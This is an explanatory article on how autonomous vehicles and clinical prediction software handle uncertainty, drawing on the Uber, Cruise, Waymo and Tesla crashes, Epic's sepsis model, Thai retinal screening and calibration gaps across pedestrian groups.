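Suppose fog hides the overturned trailer until the car is 50 metres away. At 40 mph, with braking at 7 m/s², the result depends mostly on the delay:

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 m | Stops 27 m short of the trailer |
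| 0.2 seconds (two more camera frames) | 26 m | Stops 24 m short |
| 1 second | 41 m | Stops 9 m short |
| 3 seconds (handover to a driver) | 76 m | Hits the trailer at 40 mph |

With the three-second delay, the car reaches the trailer before anyone brakes. On a wet road, shorter delays are dangerous too. If the tyres can slow the car at only 4 m/s², a one-second delay leaves it hitting the trailer at about 18 mph.

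Slowing down early gives the car more choices later. At 28 mph, it could wait three seconds for a driver to respond and still stop within 49 metres. An anomaly score that detects fog is useful for this even if it can't show which objects the classifier has misclassified. The car can slow down in response to the score before any particular object appears, without making an emergency stop.

### Waymo's flood recall

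On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but no one was injured.

The car detected the danger but failed to respond properly, so a more sensitive detector would not have solved the problem. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank in its report. However, slowing down is often a sensible compromise when the software is unsure, as in the earlier braking example, because hitting a solid object slowly does much less harm than hitting it fast.

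Deep water is different, since a slow car can float away too. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the water is too deep. A needless stop has a loss of 1 and driving on into deep water has a loss of 99, as before. Slowing has a loss of 0.2 if the water is shallow, but 90 if it is deep. The expected losses are

$$\text{stop: }1-p\qquad\text{slow: }0.2(1-p)+90p\qquad\text{drive on: }99p$$

Slowing is better than driving on only if $p$ is above about 2.2%, and better than stopping only if $p$ is below about 0.9%. No probability meets both conditions, so slowing is never the best choice. The numbers are invented, but the same result holds whenever a lower speed does little to reduce the harm.

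Waymo decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles, all those that ran the affected software and could drive without a person. It had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to stop the cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what a car would do when it reached deep water, so the remedy depends on Waymo predicting where floods will occur.

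In May, two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities. The Dallas Observer, crediting the New York Times, reports that Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

A storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. At least five Waymos got stuck on flooded streets, according to the city's mayor. Waymo halted its service across the Bay Area that morning. It halted service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the expected storms arrived.

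Waymo's recall report describes the final remedy as still in development. NHTSA marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and told the company to submit an amended one. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentions only the weather constraints and the software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on, not a finished remedy.

Pausing the whole service before a storm is a cautious fallback that only a fleet operator can use. It leaves riders without transport, but it avoids having many cars ask for help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs five minutes of remote help once a day. If the requests are spread evenly, remote operators will be helping three or four cars at a time. But if a storm makes 100 cars stop together and there are ten operators, the last cars will wait 45 minutes for help to start. San Francisco had a similar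 problem in December 2025, when Waymos blocked intersections during a power cut.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph. The operator who was supposed to supervise it was streaming a television show on her phone.

The NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had done:

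| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
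| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg early and kept detecting her. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it had no record that she was moving. If the label then stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

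Her past positions would have shown that something was crossing the road, however the software classified it. The car was still 74 metres from her 3.9 seconds before impact. By the formula above, allowing for Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her during that second.

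Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake only if it could still prevent the collision within the same limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

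When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph, but with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have been about 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped much less than removing both the delay and the limit. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. This would have stopped it in about 21 metres, which is just enough in theory but leaves almost no time for the brakes to respond.

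Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many, if any, followed needless braking. But the car could have braked partially during the one-second check. Braking at 3 m/s² would have cut its speed by almost 7 mph, and a false alarm would have caused only a brief slowdown.

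Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

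After the crash, Uber changed its software so that objects kept their tracking history when their labels changed. The new version could also brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but this is the company's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied.

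Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the drive, and a monitor for degraded sensing might also have detected nothing wrong. A monitor for repeated changes in an object's label could have warned of the problem several seconds before impact.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

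Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. After hitting her, the robotaxi misclassified the collision as a side impact, so its software made it pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified both the part of it that had hit her and its own position.

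The car chose to pull over based on its own estimate that it had been in a minor side impact, and that estimate was wrong. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. But such an estimate is likely to fail in a collision, which can damage sensors or leave a person where the sensors can't detect them.

The car had reason to stay still even without certainty that someone was underneath. Suppose staying still needlessly has a loss of 1 and moving with a person under the car has a loss of 999. By the earlier braking rule, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.1%. Calibrated uncertainty about the collision could therefore have been enough to prevent the dragging, but the planner would not receive that uncertainty if it were given only a single confident label such as "side impact".

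Cruise recalled the software on 7 November. The company said, in a description quoted by NHTSA, that after some collisions the car might attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The recalled versions affected 950 vehicles.

By then California had suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Cruise says the state did this on 24 October and gave as one reason the company's failure to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the external reports that Cruise commissioned, notes that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut its workforce by 24%.

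A car that stops also needs a reliable rule for moving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a related problem in which Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but set off too early.

### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

Staying still is dangerous on a fast road. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that the news site Electrek matched to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. In each, a 2020 Model 3 was stationary in a live freeway lane, and its driver died after another vehicle hit it.

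The first crash happened at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October, on the I-4 in Seminole County, Florida. The car was in the centre lane when a lorry knocked it into another lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit the other car from behind on the Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona.

Tesla reported that a driver assistance system was verified as engaged in both cars. However, it redacted the descriptions of the crashes and the software versions as confidential business information, so the public can't tell why either car was stationary. The driver assistance system, the driver or a mechanical fault might have stopped it. The crashes also don't show that a monitor raised a false alarm or that a fallback worked badly.

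A car that stops after a warning can be in serious danger from the traffic behind it. A lorry travelling at 65 mph covers 100 metres in about 3.4 seconds, and at night its driver may not realise at first that the car ahead isn't moving. A stop that is safe on a city street may therefore be a poor fallback on a freeway, even with the hazard lights on.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

A car needs some way to decide which warning should trigger which fallback. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a design in which two monitors check the car's perception software and each has its own response:

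- The function monitor compares the objects detected by several different AI models. If one model disagrees with the others, the car ignores its output and continues with the rest.
- The anomaly monitor looks for objects or behaviour missing from the training data. If it finds any, the car switches from AI perception to simpler software that finds objects in lidar data using fixed rules about size and shape.

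The function monitor checks only a zone around the car. The zone's size and shape depend on factors such as speed, steering angle and braking distance. This prevents alarms about distant objects that don't matter yet. If the car can't continue safely, it makes a controlled stop. It can also alert a remote control centre, where an operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Whenever either monitor raises an alarm, the car records the data so that developers can retrain the AI models.

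Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German parking lot. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model labelled it a truck, while the lidar model gave it no label. The monitor detected the disagreement once the box entered the zone, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

To test the anomaly monitor, the researchers had an actor lie on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying down, so the monitor flagged the actor and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recorded data and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the actor as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

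These tests show that a monitor can trigger a stop in a real car, but they leave most of the design untested. Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and give no detection or false alarm rates. They also did not test the switch to the simpler lidar software, the feature that distinguishes the design from a monitor that always stops the car. That software represents pedestrians as cylinders, which may work poorly for someone lying on the road.

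The function monitor is meant to follow a majority of the models, but the test car had only two, so when they disagreed, it couldn't determine which to ignore. A third model would allow a vote, but the majority could still be wrong if fog caused the same error in two of the three.

The repeated test with the actor also shows why an anomaly monitor can't replace a good planner. After retraining, the person was no longer an anomaly, so the monitor no longer stopped the car. The ordinary planning software now had to stop the car or steer it around the person, and the test did not evaluate that software.

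Aslam and colleagues tested two responses, both emergency stops. An emergency stop is nearly always safe in a parking lot, but on a freeway at night the car would also need to account for the traffic behind it.

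## How drivers and clinicians respond to more reliable systems

When driver assistance fails, the driver has to notice and take over. Drivers get better at this with practice, so making failures rarer may also make drivers worse at catching them. Hospital staff do a similar job when software warns them about a patient, but they often have the opposite problem of too many warnings.

### Why rarer failures can weaken supervision

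Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less closely because it usually works. It can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a driver covers 1,000 km a month in a car that needs correcting once every 100 km. She intervenes about ten times a month, so she knows what failures look like and expects another one soon. If the car fails at random about once every 10,000 km, she has a 55% chance of seeing no failures in her first six months. If she sees none, her experience gives her no reason to think that the system can fail or that glancing at her phone is dangerous.

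When a reliable system does fail, the driver may not be looking at the road. Even if an alarm makes her look up, she has to work out what is happening and choose between braking and steering, with little recent practice at either. Paying someone to watch does not solve the problem, because paid operators can be inattentive too, as Uber's was in Tempe.

The remaining failures may also be harder to catch. Developers can find and fix common failures most easily, which leaves the unusual ones. Some of these are hard for people to catch too. For example, fog that hides an overturned trailer from the camera also hides it from the driver.

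### The break-even catch rate

Suppose a car has $N$ failures over some distance and its driver catches a share $c$ of them. A new version has only a fraction $r$ as many failures, and the driver now catches a share $c'$. The number of uncaught failures stays the same when

$$N(1-c)=rN(1-c')\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c'=1-\frac{1-c}{r}$$

Suppose the old version of a car's driving software fails 100 times and the driver catches 90% of the failures, so ten go uncaught. If the new version fails 50 times, she has to catch 80% to keep the number at ten. If she catches only 70%, 15 failures go uncaught, and the car is more dangerous even though its software fails half as often.

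| Catch rate before | Break-even catch rate after failures halve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% |

Complacency is most likely to outweigh the benefit of greater reliability when a developer makes a modest improvement to a system that people had been supervising well. If the improvement halves a car's failures, a driver who used to catch 99% of them makes the car more dangerous than before by catching only 97%. A driver who used to catch only half could stop watching and the car would be no worse. After a larger improvement that cuts failures to a tenth, even a driver who used to catch 90% could catch none without increasing the number that go uncaught.

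Slower responses can also cancel the benefit of fewer failures. Suppose each failure leaves the driver between 2 and 10 seconds to act, with every time in that range equally likely. A driver who needs 3 seconds is too late for one failure in eight, and a driver who needs 4 seconds is too late for one in four. If the system fails half as often but the driver's response slows from 3 seconds to 4, the number of uncaught failures stays the same. If it slows to 5 seconds, the number rises by 50%.

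### Experiments on people and automation

In 2014, human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments to see how people perform as machines take over more of a task. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, from those that only draw attention to information or analyse it to those that choose an action and carry it out. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

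| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help until it failed. The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only supply information with systems that also help choose or carry out an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves. A driver assistance system that steers and brakes takes away most of those choices.

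These results are only indirect evidence about reliability, because the experiments varied how much the automation did, not how often it failed, though earlier research had found a similar pattern for alarms of different reliability. The analysis also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a laboratory correlation to a hospital ward or a motorway, but it is not evidence that complacency is less likely there.

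Research on driving itself is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some studies found that partial automation made mental workload worse for driving, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Workload is a poor guide to safety here, since a driver may find the task easy because she has stopped checking the road.

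### The Fairfield crash and driver monitoring

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The officers were at the scene of an earlier fatal crash. The highway patrol said that flares and cones marked the closure and that several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026).

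The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with the car in Full Self-Driving mode. Digital Trends (2026) stresses that investigators had not independently confirmed this, and that the car's data logs could show what the system was doing. NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) opens by stating as fact that the system was in use, but the highway patrol post it quotes attributes that claim to the driver.

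Even if the driver's account is accurate, it does not show that the system's reliability made him inattentive, because people fall asleep in ordinary cars too. An ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane, while one that steers itself may carry on at full speed until it meets something it can't handle. Driver assistance could prevent some crashes by sleeping drivers and cause others. To compare these effects, researchers would need to know how many people fall asleep while using driver assistance, including those who arrive safely.

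Carmakers can try to counter complacency by monitoring the driver. Digital Trends reports that since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that follows the driver's face and eyes. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with dolls' heads.

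Tesla strengthened the warnings in Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, after a recall in December 2023. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA later found crashes in cars that already had the update. The update may still have helped, but the crashes show that warnings do not ensure that drivers watch the road.

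### Alarm fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals use software to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. A sepsis alert supplies information and leaves the choice of action to clinicians, so they have less opportunity than drivers to become complacent. However, the alerts interrupt them, and too many false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding.

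The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose electronic record system many US hospitals use. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and a hospital can set an alert for scores above a threshold.

In an influential study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the first version on 38,455 past hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 63%, not far above guessing. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight of those alerts would have been for a patient with sepsis.

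The added benefit was smaller still, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis already. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It raised alerts during about 38 hospital stays for each patient it might have helped.

Epic disputed the study. In a reply quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. Doctors and nurses on a ward could use a higher threshold, which would raise fewer false alarms. Epic also cited the 183 patients as evidence of the model's value, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

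Both points are fair, but a higher threshold can't fix how poorly the model separates patients. It reduces false alarms only by missing even more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but considered Epic's definition based on billing codes too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

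The right alert threshold also depends on how staff respond to it. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of its alerts, so 54% of cases get an early response. The hospital lowers the threshold to catch 80% of cases, but staff now act on only 60% of alerts because there are more false alarms. The share of cases with an early response falls to 48%. The lower threshold would increase that share only if staff acted on more than 67.5% of alerts.

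Another weakness of the first version was that its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. An alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics adds another interruption but no new information.

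### A better model that still raises many false alarms

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site. It did nearly as well when the study counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so it seems to depend less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

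Two other studies ran the second version without showing staff the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. The table compares results for whole hospital visits or stays.

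| Hospitals | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 test | 1 | 63% | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 65–84% | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2 | 82–92% | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tufts Medicine | 2 | 86% | 62% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 89% | 82% | 11% |

At the four health systems, the new version produced 3 to 7 false alarms for each real one, compared with 6 to 13 for the old version. Most alerts are still false because sepsis is uncommon.

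Counting by stay also understates how many alerts staff receive, because a patient whose score is high at 20 different times counts as a single alert. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this measure, the AUROC fell from 86% to 62%, and the number of false alerts for each real one rose from 6 to 24.

Hospitals often reduce repeated alerts by muting them for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUROC fell to 53%, which is barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms mute later alerts that matter. For example, a false alert at 8 a.m. would mute the system until 4 p.m. If the patient's score rose again at 1 p.m. and sepsis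 began at 5 p.m., staff would get one hour's warning instead of four.

That result comes from one hospital system and a version without local training. The scores were also hidden from staff, so the test could not show whether a nurse would have watched the patient more closely after the first alert. If nurses would have done so, muting would do less harm than the AUROC suggests.

Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases under a definition common in research and 2,366 under one that US hospitals use for quality reporting. A nurse might reasonably find an alert useful if it drew attention to a patient who was deteriorating for a reason other than sepsis.

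None of the sepsis evaluations in the table measured alarm fatigue directly. They counted alerts, which gives a good estimate of the burden on staff but doesn't show how staff respond to it. Wong and colleagues studied a model that was in use, but did not design their study to test whether it saved lives. The second version is clearly a better predictor than the first, but it may still make little difference if staff have learned to ignore its alerts.

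### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

A model can reduce errors by refusing inputs that it can't judge reliably, but staff still have to care for the patient. Google tested such a model in Thailand to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could provide.

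Nurses at the clinics normally assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, who can sometimes judge part of a blurred image. When the system rejects an image, the nurse has to take another photograph or refer the patient, which adds to the nurse's work and may make someone with healthy eyes travel for an examination. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, an open letter about the findings, concluded that the technology wasn't yet working well in practice.

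Refusals can affect a larger share of patients than of photographs. If the system refuses 10% of photographs independently and each patient needs one photograph per eye, 19% of patients will have at least one refused. In practice, refusals are likely to cluster by clinic. Poor lighting could spoil most of one clinic's photographs while a better-equipped clinic has few problems, so an average across clinics wouldn't show where the system is least usable.

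*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai study that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral. This figure includes patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or images the system couldn't grade, so it doesn't show how many journeys were due to ungradable images alone. The system was about 95% accurate for sight-threatening disease, but regional specialists also checked every image. Their checks made the study safer for patients, but the results don't show what happens when nobody checks.

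The value of referring every patient with an unclear photograph depends on how many attend the appointment. Suppose the system rejects photographs from 200 patients, ten of whom need treatment, and refers them all to a specialist. If 70% attend, the specialist sees seven of the ten, along with 133 people who did not need to come. Now suppose the system had graded the unclear photographs and detected eight of the ten. If 90% of patients attend after hearing that they have signs of disease, the specialist again sees about seven of the ten, with far fewer needless journeys and much less of the specialist's time used.

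Epic's second sepsis model also leaves some patients without a usable score, though this is less obvious. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, because those scores are unreliable. At the four health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. The researchers excluded these patients when they set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, the model therefore caught about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance.

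### Showing people a model's confidence

Software can show people how confident it is and let them decide, instead of raising an alarm or refusing an input. This works only if they know what the number means. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, even though the scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages. At the four health systems, the score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A doctor who moved between them could find that a score of 30 triggers an alert at one hospital but not at another.

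Dutta and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a calibration error of 5%, which is large when only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

Even well-calibrated confidence may not improve the final decision. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 retinal photographs, with 95% confidence on 800 and 70% on the other 200, and both figures are accurate. On its own, it gets 760 + 140 = 900 right. A nurse who sees the confidence for each photograph accepts the model's answers on the 800 and uses her own judgement on the other 200. If she gets 140 or fewer of those right, the final decisions are no more accurate than the model's alone.

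| Nurse's accuracy on the 200 uncertain photographs | Correct answers together | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 920 | 20 more |
| 70% | 900 | No difference |
| 60% | 880 | 20 fewer |

Showing the model's confidence is meant to make the nurse rely on it more when it is more likely to be right, and in all three cases she does. But the joint decision improves only if she is better than the model at assessing the photographs on which its confidence is low. If blur makes those photographs just as hard for her to assess, she would do better to accept the model's answer despite its low confidence. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess photographs, so the same display could improve decisions in one clinic and worsen them in another.

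Clearer displays might also help people take over when automation fails. The pooled analysis of the 18 experiments showed no such effect, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

Displayed confidence can do the most harm when conditions change. Suppose a clinic's lighting is poor, and the model is right on only 75% of the 800 photographs it still rates at 95% confidence. The nurse would have been right on 80% of them on her own. If she trusts the display, she gets 600 right instead of 640, and the high rating gives her no reason to look again.

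## Unequal errors and harmful uses

A confidence display can be accurate on average and still mislead the staff of one badly lit clinic, or misstate how reliable the system is for a particular group of people. Small groups have little effect on an average, so a developer can improve a system's overall accuracy and calibration while making it worse for children or wheelchair users.

### How an average can hide a group

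Suppose a network predicts whether each of 1,000 pedestrians will step into the road, and states 90% confidence every time. Of these pedestrians, 900 are adults and 100 are children. The developer then retrains the network:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Right about adults | 720 of 900 (80%) | 837 of 900 (93%) |
| Right about children | 80 of 100 (80%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Right overall | 80% | 90% |
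| Overall calibration error | 10% | 0% |
| Calibration error for children | 10% | 27% |

The new network scores better than the old one on both overall measures, but it makes 37 mistakes about children, compared with 20 for the old one. It is three points underconfident about adults and 27 points overconfident about children. Because there are nine times as many adults, these two errors cancel exactly in the overall average.

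Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=p,\;G=g)=p$$

for every confidence $p$ and every group $g$. Lowering the stated confidence for children to 63% would nearly achieve it here. The network would still make the same 37 mistakes, but the planner could leave children more room. The software would also have to recognise which pedestrians are children, which is hard at a distance.

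### What multicalibration guarantees

A network can be calibrated for children and calibrated at night, yet overconfident about children at night. Multicalibration, the subject of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), deals with overlapping groups like these. The developer chooses a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. Roughly, the predictor must then satisfy

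$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-v\mid p(X)=v,\;X\in S\,]\,\big|\le\alpha$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every probability $v$ that it reports, where $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A developer can do this by searching for a slice of the data where the average gap exceeds $\alpha$, such as children at night for whom the network's confidence is 90%, then shifting the predictions in that slice by the gap and searching again. If the slice holds a share $s$ of the data and its gap is $d$, each shift lowers the mean squared error by $sd^2$. In the example above, correcting the confidence for children lowers it by 0.1 × 0.27², or about 0.007. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. The 2017 paper proves that for any collection of large groups, a multicalibrated predictor exists that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions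 of the groups.

The guarantee covers only groups that someone put in the collection and that are large enough to measure. It also doesn't make the network equally accurate for everyone.

### Pedestrian detection by age, skin tone and light

Researchers have measured such gaps in pedestrian detectors, which find people in camera images. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes. Annotators had labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender and, in one collection, their skin tone. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the eight detectors missed.

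| Comparison | Missed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults 26.9% | Children 46.6% |
| Gender, by day | Men 20.2% | Women 20.0% |
| Gender, at night | Men 36.6% | Women 40.1% |
| Skin tone | Lighter 31.1% | Darker 38.6% |

The age gap is the most reliable of these results. All eight detectors missed a significantly higher share of children than adults. The detector with the best average performance had one of the largest relative gaps, missing 6.9% of adults and 28.3% of children. Li and colleagues attribute the gap largely to size, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors are worse at detecting small objects. They later repeated the test with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap remained. This rules out the makeup of the test sample as the cause, but a shortage of children in the training data could still contribute.

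The skin-tone gap did not persist after Li and colleagues revised the study and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the original results, YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly all of it, with gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six detectors had an average gap of 0.2 points. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 3.5% of darker-skinned ones, and the averages for all eight detectors were 25.5% and 25.9%, respectively.

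An earlier and much-cited study had also reported a skin-tone gap. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes. Their result depends on how precisely a detector must place its box around a person. The usual measure is the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover:

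$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of both boxes together}}$$

When a predicted box had to overlap the labelled one by 75% to count as correct, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. Li and colleagues used 50% and took their skin-tone labels from the same collection, so their revised result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' at that setting. The detectors found both groups about equally often but seem to have placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people.

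A badly placed bounding box can matter even when it counts as a correct detection. Suppose a box cuts off the bottom 30% of a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away. The box passes a test that requires 50% overlap with the true box, but fails one that requires 75%. If a car has a camera 1.4 metres above the road and estimates distance from where the pedestrian's feet seem to touch the ground, it would place the pedestrian 31 metres away. Lidar or radar could correct the error.

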